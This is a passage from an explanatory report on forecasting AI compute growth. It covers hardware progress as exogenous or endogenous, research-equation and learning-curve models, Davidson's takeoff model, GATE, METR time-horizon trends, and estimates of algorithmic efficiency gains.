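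A hardware variable can also be exogenous and still be correlated with spending. For example, a modeller can draw both growth rates at the start of each run from a joint distribution in which they tend to be high or low together, and then hold both fixed for the rest of the run. Conversely, spending could affect hardware in two ways that roughly cancel out, leaving little correlation between them despite the causal link.

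Treating hardware progress as exogenous is a modelling choice. Modellers who make it know that chips don't improve by themselves, but they assume that the causes left out of the model are too weak or too slow to matter over the forecast period.

### What correlation does to a forecast

Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If hardware growth and spending growth have standard deviations of σ_h and σ_s, in OOM a year, and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their sum is:

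**√(σ_h² + σ_s² + 2ρσ_hσ_s)**

Suppose the two standard deviations are 0.1 for hardware and 0.3 for spending. The hardware value is close to the yearly volatility of transistor costs in Farmer and Lafond's data, while the spending value is only illustrative. The table applies them to the worked example, in which physical compute grows 5.2× a year, and assumes that growth in OOM follows a normal distribution.

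| Correlation | Standard deviation of the sum | 90% range for one year's growth |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 OOM | 1.9× to 14× |
| 0 | 0.32 OOM | 1.6× to 17× |
| +0.5 | 0.36 OOM | 1.3× to 20× |

The median is 5.2× in every row. Correlation changes only the width of the range, and the differences grow over time. With new draws every year, the 90% range after five years extends by a factor of 15 on either side of the median with no correlation, 21 at a correlation of +0.5, and 9 at −0.5.

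Spending alone would give a standard deviation of 0.30. Adding hardware progress that is uncorrelated with spending raises this only to 0.32, so in this example the correlation matters more than hardware's own uncertainty. If the correlation is below about −0.17, the total is more predictable than spending alone, because hardware progress tends to offset part of any error in the spending forecast.

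Correlation also lets a forecaster learn about one variable from the other. If spending grows 0.3 orders of magnitude faster than expected in some year, the best estimate of hardware growth for that year rises from 1.49× to 1.67× at a correlation of +0.5 and falls to 1.33× at −0.5. With no correlation, it stays at 1.49×.

Davidson put correlations of this kind into a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, described in a summary published by Open Philanthropy. If investment in one area of AI grows quickly in a run, investment in the others, including chip research, tends to grow quickly too. Davidson suspected that these correlations were too strong and made extreme outcomes too common, but the simulation also excluded parameter values outside a fixed range, which makes extreme outcomes less common.

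### Demand pays for research and raises prices

The main reason to expect a positive correlation is that demand for AI increases funding for chip research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that semiconductor research has grown unusually fast because demand for better chips has. A common shock could also produce a positive correlation. For example, a war that closed the most advanced chip factories would probably reduce both investment in AI and the amount of computing each dollar buys.

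When AI companies want more chips than factories can make, prices rise and a dollar buys less computing. For example, H100 rental prices rose 40% during the recent surge in demand. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* deliberately leaves this effect out by treating spending as a measure of the number of chips, and computing per dollar as a measure of computing per chip.

Prices can respond to demand within weeks, while research takes years to produce a better chip. The correlation between growth in spending and improvement in performance per dollar may therefore be negative from one year to the next and positive over a decade. Epoch AI's sales data fit a negative short-term correlation, since spending on AI chips grew more slowly in 2025 than the year before, while performance per dollar improved faster. But this is a single year-to-year change, and it coincided with the arrival of Blackwell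 chips, which is enough to explain it.

Errors in the data can also create a negative correlation between measured spending and measured hardware progress. An analyst who overestimates a chip's price by 10% will overestimate spending on it by 10% and underestimate its performance per dollar by 9%. If such errors vary from year to year, the two measures will move in opposite directions even if the true values are unrelated. The estimate of the chips' total computing power is unaffected, because the two errors cancel when spending is multiplied by performance per dollar.

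With so little evidence, a modeller would do better to run the simulation at several correlations, perhaps from −0.5 to +0.5, than to treat one as known.

### Producing hardware progress from research

A model can go further and calculate hardware progress from its causes. The usual research equation is:

**dH/dt = θ × H^(1−β) × R^λ**

H is computing per dollar, dH/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how well research can be done in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as chips improve.

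Dividing both sides by H gives the growth rate:

**growth rate of H = θ × R^λ / H^β**

If research effort stays constant, H keeps rising, the denominator grows and progress slows. For the growth rate to stay constant, the numerator and the denominator must grow equally fast, so λ times the growth rate of research must equal β times the growth rate of H. The steady growth rate is therefore:

**g_H = λ × g_R / β**

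(These are continuous growth rates. A continuous rate of 35% a year multiplies a quantity by e^0.35, or 1.42, each year.)

Bloom and colleagues estimated β from the history of Moore's law. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, using patents to work out how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors. They then divided this spending by the average income of male college graduates to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, that number rose 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year. Setting λ to 1, they calculated a β of 0.2.

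Other ways of counting the companies' research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that if the data missed more research in the early years than in later ones, the true increase would be smaller. They also measured transistor counts, which are a poor guide to computing per dollar.

A β of 0.2 is low. The same calculation gives 3.4 for the whole US economy, so progress gets harder much more quickly there. Semiconductor research needs far more people than it used to, mainly because the industry has made so much progress. If β is also 0.2 for computing per dollar, growth of 1.49× a year requires research effort to grow about 8% a year.

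Past growth can mostly be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β. In a robustness test with λ at 0.75, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.15, and the steady growth rate is 35%, the same as with λ at 1. The two values of λ give different forecasts when research effort changes suddenly. Suppose research effort doubles overnight and then keeps growing at its old rate. If computing per dollar was growing 1.49× a year before the jump, then after ten years it would be 8.9 times what it would have been without the jump if λ is 1, and 6.0 times if λ is 0.75. A forecaster who expects AI to cause such a jump therefore needs to know λ itself, but Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on its value.

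### Producing hardware progress from production

A different approach makes progress depend on how much an industry has produced. In 1936, Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because workers and engineers learn by doing. Applied to computing, this means that computing per dollar, H, is proportional to C^w, where C is all the computing power the industry has ever produced and w is a constant.

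In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They repeatedly picked a past year, fitted each law to the data before it, and forecast the costs after it. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, but a constant yearly improvement, which they call Moore's law, was almost as good. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also gives Wright's law only a slight advantage.

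The two laws perform similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If production grows by a constant percentage each year, so does cumulative production, and Wright's law then also predicts a constant yearly improvement. The exponent w equals the growth rate of H divided by that of C, both in logarithms. Nagy and colleagues confirmed that this relation holds closely in their data. They also tried a law that combines learning with the passage of time, but dropped it because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well, which shows how hard it is to separate the two causes.

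The laws give different predictions when production stops growing exponentially. Suppose the computing power of the chips produced each year has been growing 5.2× a year, like physical compute in the worked example. Then w is 0.17/0.72, or 0.24, and each doubling of cumulative production raises computing per dollar by 18%. The table shows what happens to computing per dollar if spending on chips and chip research then stays flat.

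| What drives hardware progress | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone (exogenous, 1.49× a year) | 2.2× | 7.3× | 54× |
| Research (β = 0.2, λ = 1) | 2.1× | 5.4× | 19× |
| Cumulative production (w = 0.24) | 1.5× | 1.9× | 2.3× |

In the earlier example, spending stopped growing after year three, but physical compute still grew 310× over five years because hardware kept improving at 1.49×. With the research equation, the growth falls to about 295×, and with the learning curve, to about 210×.

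The learning curve is probably too pessimistic here. Its exponent attributes all recent progress to the recent boom in AI chips, but GPU performance per dollar was already improving by about a third each year between 2006 and 2021, mostly before AI companies were major customers. Nagy and colleagues' data can't settle the question, because production grew roughly exponentially in almost all of their cases. The research equation seems the better guide to a slowdown in spending. According to that equation, treating hardware as exogenous causes a small error over two years and a large one over ten.

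### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes a research equation in its forecast of AI capability. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines the share of human tasks that AI can perform. AI then does that share of the work in chip research, software research and the wider economy. The additional research raises computing per dollar, which makes the next training run larger.

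To estimate the returns to chip research, Davidson divided the growth of computing per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. The result, r, is the number of times computing per dollar doubles when cumulative spending doubles once.

| Period | r | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
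| 2006–2022 (GPUs only) | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose an r of 5.2. When λ is 1, r equals 1/β, so this corresponds to a β of 0.19, almost the same as the 0.2 from Moore's law. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Davidson took the spending data from Bloom and colleagues.

Human investment affects hardware slowly in this model. Davidson assumes that after companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, annual spending on chip research grows 17% a year, up from about 5%. But progress depends on cumulative spending, most of which happened years earlier. Five years after the change, cumulative spending is growing only about 8% a year. At an r of 5.2, computing per dollar then improves by a factor of 1.55 a year, compared with 1.30 at the start.

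AI can speed up research much more abruptly. If AI systems take over half of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles the work done. The increase could reach 8× if AI systems also did far more of the automated tasks than people had done. Automating a fifth of the tasks would multiply the work done by between 1.25 and 1.95. The model also limits the speed-up, because some tasks need machines and laboratories. Without more equipment, even unlimited AI labour would speed up chip research only about 100-fold, a figure Davidson calls a wild guess.

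The 17% growth rate is also weakly supported. Davidson based it on cases such as US defence research, which grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and Nvidia's research budget, which grew 19% a year from 2016 to 2021. *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth*, an essay that draws on views from the semiconductor industry, accepts that extrapolating broad trends is usually better for medium- and long-range forecasts. However, it says a major weakness of Davidson's and Cotra's models is that they treat some of their most important parameters only briefly.

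### GATE

*GATE* uses the same research equation, with investment in chip research as R. It does not track AI labour separately. AI speeds up chip research indirectly, by making the economy richer and investment in better chips more worthwhile. A simulated planner divides investment among chips, chip research, software research and everything else to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Real chip companies don't invest this way, because their competitors and customers receive part of the benefit of their research. An optional setting makes the planner ignore part of that benefit and invest less.

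*GATE* also has a ceiling on hardware efficiency, and the growth rate falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude left below it. If the ceiling were 1,000 times today's level, a 32-fold improvement would halve the growth rate that the same research effort would otherwise produce.

Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* includes scarcity, so each unit of computing power costs more when the world expands its stock of chips quickly. With an adjustment parameter of 1 and an exponent of 2.5 in its cost formula, each unit costs 1.24 times the basic price if the world buys new chips equal to 30% of its existing computing power in a year. If it buys 100%, each unit costs 1.86 times the basic price, so a dollar buys a third less than in the 30% case with the same technology. *GATE* can therefore produce a positive or negative correlation between investment and computing power per dollar, because investment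 improves chips through research but makes them more expensive through scarcity.

*GATE* applies better hardware only to new chips, while better software improves every chip already installed. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power, loses 30 over a year to wear and obsolescence, and buys 130, ending with 200. If the new chips had provided twice the computing power for the same money, it would have ended with 330, or 65% more. An algorithm twice as efficient would have doubled the effective compute of the whole stock. The difference shrinks when the stock grows quickly, because most of the chips are then new.

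### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, leaves out this feedback from AI to hardware, so AI systems in the model never design chips or run chip factories. It treats compute growth as an external input and focuses on how AI systems speed up software research, first by writing code and later by choosing better experiments.

| Model | Source of hardware progress | How AI speeds it up | Chip scarcity |
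|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Cumulative research | AI does part of the research | Left out |
| *GATE* | Investment in research | AI growth makes more investment possible | Fast expansion costs more |
| AI Futures Model | Set outside the model | Left out | Left out |

The omission matters most in runs where software progress slows. In some of these, AI systems automate all software research but then need more compute to keep improving, and faster chip research could supply that compute.

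Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, corrected for this by judgement. The model forecasts the time between AI that can do all of a project's coding and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. With Lifland's parameters, it gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance that it takes less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%.

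The main reasons included automated chip research, chip production and general economic growth. Lifland also expected AI developers to move towards research that needs less compute, so hardware accounts for only part of the change. Still, the sizes of the two adjustments make sense because hardware has longer lead times than software, so leaving it out should matter less for the one-year forecast (4 percentage points) than for the three-year forecast (17 points).

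An adjustment made outside the model is simple, and readers can easily undo it. But nobody can check it against chip data or see how it would change if factories took longer to build.

### AI in chip design

How soon the feedback becomes important depends on how much chip research AI can do. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip, from 2020, arranges a chip's components within hours, a job that can take engineers weeks or months. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPUs, although some outside researchers dispute that they are better than those from existing design software. In 2025, another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies matrices. Google's engineers accepted the change, but their standard design tools caught the same waste at a later stage.

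These are real contributions to single steps of chip design, but they don't show what share of all chip research AI performs, which Davidson's model requires. Chip research also includes developing new manufacturing processes, for which researchers have to make and measure test chips. AI can help choose and interpret those experiments, but they still take time on expensive machines.

A better chip design also takes time to reach customers. About two years passed between the first sales of Nvidia's H100 and those of its Blackwell chips. For improvements that need a new factory, *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, and Davidson found estimates of two to five years. Davidson's model uses an average delay of about one year across improvements that do and don't need new factories, but Davidson has agreed that the delay could be considerably longer if the companies that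 make factory equipment also had to build new factories. Once production starts, it takes further months or years to make enough of the new chips to provide much of the world's computing power.

### How long the exogenous approximation lasts

The research equation shows roughly how large the error becomes. Suppose AI increases chip research by 25% or doubles it, starting now. These are Davidson's lowest estimates of the effect of automating a fifth and half of the tasks, respectively. The table shows computing per dollar relative to an exogenous forecast of 1.49× a year, with β at 0.2 and λ at 1. The last row gives the high end of Epoch AI's 90% interval, relative to the same forecast.

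| Increase in chip research | Delay before sales | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | 1 year | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 1.25× | 3 years | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 2× | 1 year | 2.0× | 3.3× | 7.9× |
| 2× | 3 years | 1.0× | 2.0× | 5.9× |
| None (growth of 1.66× a year) | – | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.9× |

If AI increases chip research by 25%, the error stays within the existing uncertainty about the growth rate even after ten years. If AI doubles it, the error exceeds that uncertainty within three years if the delay is short, and within five if it is long. The true effect of a doubling would probably be somewhat smaller, since λ is likely to be below 1 for a sudden increase.

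The accuracy of treating hardware progress as independent therefore depends less on the number of years forecast than on how close AI is to automating research. In Davidson's simulation, the median improvement in computing per dollar is 1.25× a year ten years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, 1.29× five years before, 1.8× two years before, and about 10× one year before. An exogenous curve would be almost right for the first half of that decade and far too low at the end. The model assumes no delay between developing an AI system and using it, so in practice the acceleration would probably lag further behind the AI systems that cause it.

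Treating hardware progress as exogenous is a good approximation for forecasts of up to about three years, because most of the chips that companies will buy in that time are already on sale or in development. For forecasts of three to five years, it is acceptable if the forecaster expects AI to do only a small part of chip research. Beyond five years, it works only for scenarios in which AI remains a minor tool for chip designers and demand for chips keeps growing. To keep the model simple, a forecaster can add a second hardware curve that speeds up a few years after AI starts to do a large share of chip research, and assign that curve a probability.

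## How cheaper computing turns into greater capability

Cheaper computing makes AI more capable only when developers use the extra operations. They can train larger systems or run more research experiments, many of which are small training runs that test a new method. They can also let a finished system compute for longer before it answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as another way to improve results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for training, experiments and inference as separate inputs, because a shortage of any one can slow progress even when the others are plentiful.

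Better chips make training runs, experiments and computation at the time of use cheaper all at once, whereas a bigger budget can go to just one of them. But the identity for effective compute counts hardware's contribution only through larger training runs. If cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments and they find a better method, the gain counts as algorithmic efficiency. The identity also leaves out longer computation at the time of use. Hardware's 15% share of growth in effective compute could therefore be too low, by an amount that depends mainly on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments.

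### From compute growth to time horizon growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put training and experiments into one model. An AI system's time horizon, Y, depends on effective training compute:

**Y = F(A × C)**

C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and F is a smooth function. Because A and C multiply, their continuous growth rates add. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ percent, then:

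**growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)**

The number γ is the elasticity of time horizon to compute. To explain where A comes from, Whitfill and his co-authors use the same research equation that *GATE* uses for chips, with experimental compute, E, as the only input:

**dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ**

As with chips, progress settles at a steady rate:

**growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E**

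Compute is growing so fast that A gets halfway to this rate within months. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, which gives:

**growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute**

The 1 stands for larger training runs and λ/β for better algorithms found through more experiments.

The time horizons METR measured doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute, which Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, also grew at a roughly constant rate. If both growth rates were constant and λ/β is fixed, γ must have been constant too, which makes time horizon growth proportional to compute growth. If compute growth halved from 0.72 to 0.36 orders of magnitude a year (from 5.2× to 2.3×), the doubling time would rise from seven months to fourteen.

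The research equation is the most disputable part of the model. It omits research labour, whether human or AI, so AI systems that do research cannot speed up progress in this model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an acceleration driven by research labour alone, and that the model applies only until such an acceleration begins.

### Two families of models

Developers often release a system in several sizes that they trained with the same methods. Within such a family, A is fixed, so if γ is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope in every family.

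Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906).

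The line flattened at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data relative to their size. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949 across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

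The resulting γ is 0.454. With the same algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

A second study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough check. It puts 179 models on one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures how capability rises with training compute in three generations of Llama, and separately fits a formula that converts capability into time horizon. Multiplying the two slopes gives a γ of 0.66 for the first Llama, 0.74 for Llama 2 and 0.44 for Llama 3.1. The last figure is close to 0.454, but both studies used Llama 3.1, so the two estimates are not fully independent. These values of γ imply that doubling the time horizon takes between 2.6 and 4.8 times the compute.

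Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their test decisive, since it covers only two families and a slightly bent curve fits even better (0.972). It also tests only γ. Because the algorithms within a family don't change, the test provides no evidence for the assumption that hardware's share depends on, which is that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute.

### A forecast with slower spending

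To see what a slowdown would do, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by the news site The Information, and assumed that spending then keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that computing per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

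AI systems then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. Milestones that require higher reliability or longer tasks are delayed more because AI systems reach the easier ones while compute is still growing quickly. If returns to compute diminish, as the bent curve suggests, the delays grow, and a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

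Hardware growth is constant throughout, so the whole slowdown comes from spending. The dates don't account for chips improving faster or slower than before, although chips matter most once spending slows. The paper's accompanying web application has the same limitation if the user enters a budget in dollars. To use a different rate of hardware growth, the user has to convert the budget to FLOP and enter that instead.

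### METR's latest measurements

Time horizons have since grown faster than even the uninterrupted trend. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

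METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. If it had doubled every seven months after that, it would have reached 40 hours around the start of 2028, so the latest models got there more than a year early. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach one month (about 167 working hours) in mid-2027.

This counts against strict proportionality between growth in compute and growth in time horizons. A doubling time of 3.6 months instead of seven means that the logarithm of time horizons is growing 1.9 times as fast. If compute growth were the only cause, it would have had to rise from 5.2× to about 25× a year. Epoch AI reports that spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing 3× to 4× a year, which is far too little to support that rise. The effect of a slowdown remains untested, because compute growth has not slowed yet.

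A more plausible explanation is that developers changed how they use compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, found that time horizons were growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) used a sizable fraction of compute. Developers can increase that fraction much faster than their total compute only while it is small. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about 10× a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

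The growth rate of time horizons is easier to measure than their level. METR's earlier set of tasks had so few long ones that METR warned, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, against relying on measurements above 16 hours. According to Tadepalli, only five of the set's 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more had lengths measured by timing people. The new set adds longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error of plausible size could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. When time horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date of a milestone by about four months, but after a slowdown it would move the date by years.

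Some multiples of time horizon may also be harder to achieve than others of the same size. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI systems, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A value of γ estimated from models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes would overstate the effect of compute on longer tasks.

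γ describes software tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. More compute may improve this kind of work less, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when nobody can quickly check the answer.

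### How fast algorithms improve

The 3× a year in the worked example is in line with a much-cited study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula in which a model's prediction error falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D). They then let each parameter and each unit of data count for more every year:

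**effective N = N × e^(a×t) and effective D = D × e^(d×t)**

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of training data (D), so algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate of a + d, where a and d are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Fitting this model to published results gives an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8× efficiency gain per year. The uncertainty interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to gains of 64× to 1.5× per year.

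Ho and colleagues' estimate, extended over 2014 to 2023, gives a total algorithmic gain of 22,000×, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. But they never observed a gain of even 10,000× in their data. They warned that some innovations may work only in large training runs, and those could not help a very small model match a large one.

### Innovations that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested that possibility in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with innovations removed one at a time and measuring how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as one with the older LSTM design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

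They next trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9× at a high prediction error to 29× at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable 2023 model, gives an advantage of 352×.

A second gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training data. Developers following an influential 2020 rule put too much of any increase in compute into model size. Under a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, they increase size and data at the same rate. The mistake wasted little compute in small runs but more in larger ones, and correcting it gave a 3.7× gain by 2023.

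Innovations that work equally well at any scale contributed a factof only 2.6, out of a total gain of about 3,360×. The 88% given earlier is the two scale-dependent changes' share of the logarithm of this total.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this total with the 22,000× and find a gap of 6.5×, which they attribute to better data, other innovations or errors in their extrapolation. The gap is somewhat larger than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000× as covering 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues calculated it from 2014. Per year, Gundlach and colleagues' total is 2.1× and Ho and colleagues' estimate is 3.0×.

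The 352× figure is also extrapolated a long way, from experiments that start at around 10^16 FLOP to runs a million times as large. The two changes would still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers were wrong by 25%. However, few researchers have tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and better settings might shrink the difference. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. It cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as ten times the training compute would have, though it requires much more computing for each answer.

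If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used for comparison. A series of ever-larger modern Transformers gains 63% in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2×, which means no yearly progress. A forecaster who takes γ from Transformers and adds past algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs would count part of the benefit of scale twice.

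Developers with little compute also benefit much less from algorithmic progress. At 10^16 FLOP, the algorithmic gain over the whole period might be only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would provide in ten years. Hardware may therefore have contributed more than algorithms for these developers.

Whitfill's and Gundlach's groups both tie algorithmic progress to compute. In Whitfill's account, developers need compute to discover better algorithms. In Gundlach's, they may already know the algorithm but need a larger training run to benefit from it. If compute stopped growing, the gains that depend on larger training runs would stop at once, leaving only innovations that work at any scale. Those innovations produced a 2.6× gain over eleven years, or 9% a year.

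### Newer estimates

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and advantages specific to one company. Shared progress multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.4× a year. For competition mathematics, the gain was 11×.

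They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and warn that progress there could slow significantly if compute stops growing at its past rate. That share probably overstates compute's role in recent growth. In their data, the compute of the best model rose almost 5,000-fold, because the best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B rather than the much larger GPT-4. At 5× a year, compute would have grown only about 14-fold over the same time and would account for 57% of the combined growth from compute and shared algorithms, close to the 60% in the worked example.

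Efficiency mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, low score fell 50-fold. Models from the same company could also differ widely in efficiency, by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

The 6× a year that Genewein and colleagues mention comes from the capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and has a range of 1× to 50×. Most of that uncertainty comes from the elasticity. Compute growth is known fairly well, so a forecaster who thinks compute has a small effect on capability must credit algorithms with more of the observed improvement. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4× a year, while the flatter slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Whitfill and colleagues get 3.5× from time horizons by the same reasoning.

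| Estimate | Measure of performance | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing scale | Predicting text | 2.1× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at a fixed scale | Predicting text | 1.09× | – |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
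| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | 3.4× | – |
| Tadepalli | Average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |

(The ranges come from different methods, so their widths are only roughly comparable.)

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 3× to 60× a year. The 3× in the worked example is a reasonable central value, but it is much less certain than the rate of hardware progress. Most of the studies behind these estimates assume that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale, because the available data rarely allow a test.

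### Hardware's share when algorithms follow compute

If compute growth causes all algorithmic progress, hardware's share of growth in effective compute rises from about 15%, counting only its direct contribution, to 24%, the same as its share of growth in physical compute. In the worked example, physical compute grows 0.72 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 0.48, so each OOM of physical compute brings another 0.67 OOM of efficiency. Hardware contributes 0.17 OOM a year directly and 0.12 through algorithms, for a total of 0.29 of the 1.19 OOM by which effective compute grows. If only 88% of algorithmic progress depends on compute, hardware's share is 23%.

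The difference becomes much larger when one input stops growing. The table uses a γ of 0.454 to convert effective compute into time horizon.

| What happens | Effective compute per year, algorithms independent | Time horizon doubles every | Effective compute per year, algorithms follow compute | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and hardware both grow | 15.6× | 7 months | 15.6× | 7 months |
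| Hardware stops | 10.5× | 8 months | 8.1× | 9 months |
| Spending stops | 4.5× | 12 months | 1.9× | 28 months |
| Both stop | 3× | 17 months | 1× | Never |

The seven months in the first row match METR's trend for 2019 to 2025, not the faster recent one. Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute hardly matters while spending grows, but it matters a great deal once spending stops growing. If it does depend on compute, all of the remaining growth ultimately comes from hardware, and the 28 months would range from 22 to 36 over Epoch AI's 90% interval for hardware progress.

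Starting from a one-week time horizon in November 2026, AI systems need about two more doublings to reach one month. Even if spending stopped growing immediately and algorithmic progress slowed along with compute growth, those doublings would take less than five years, so AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2031, ahead of the 2033 forecast.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

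The opposing view is that more or better researchers could keep algorithms improving without more compute. AI systems could supply much of that labour and may already have started. METR found that AI might be speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, according to Newsroom America. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain how to interpret it.

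Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute and labour have equal weights, a standard formula for research effort is:

**effort = [½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))**

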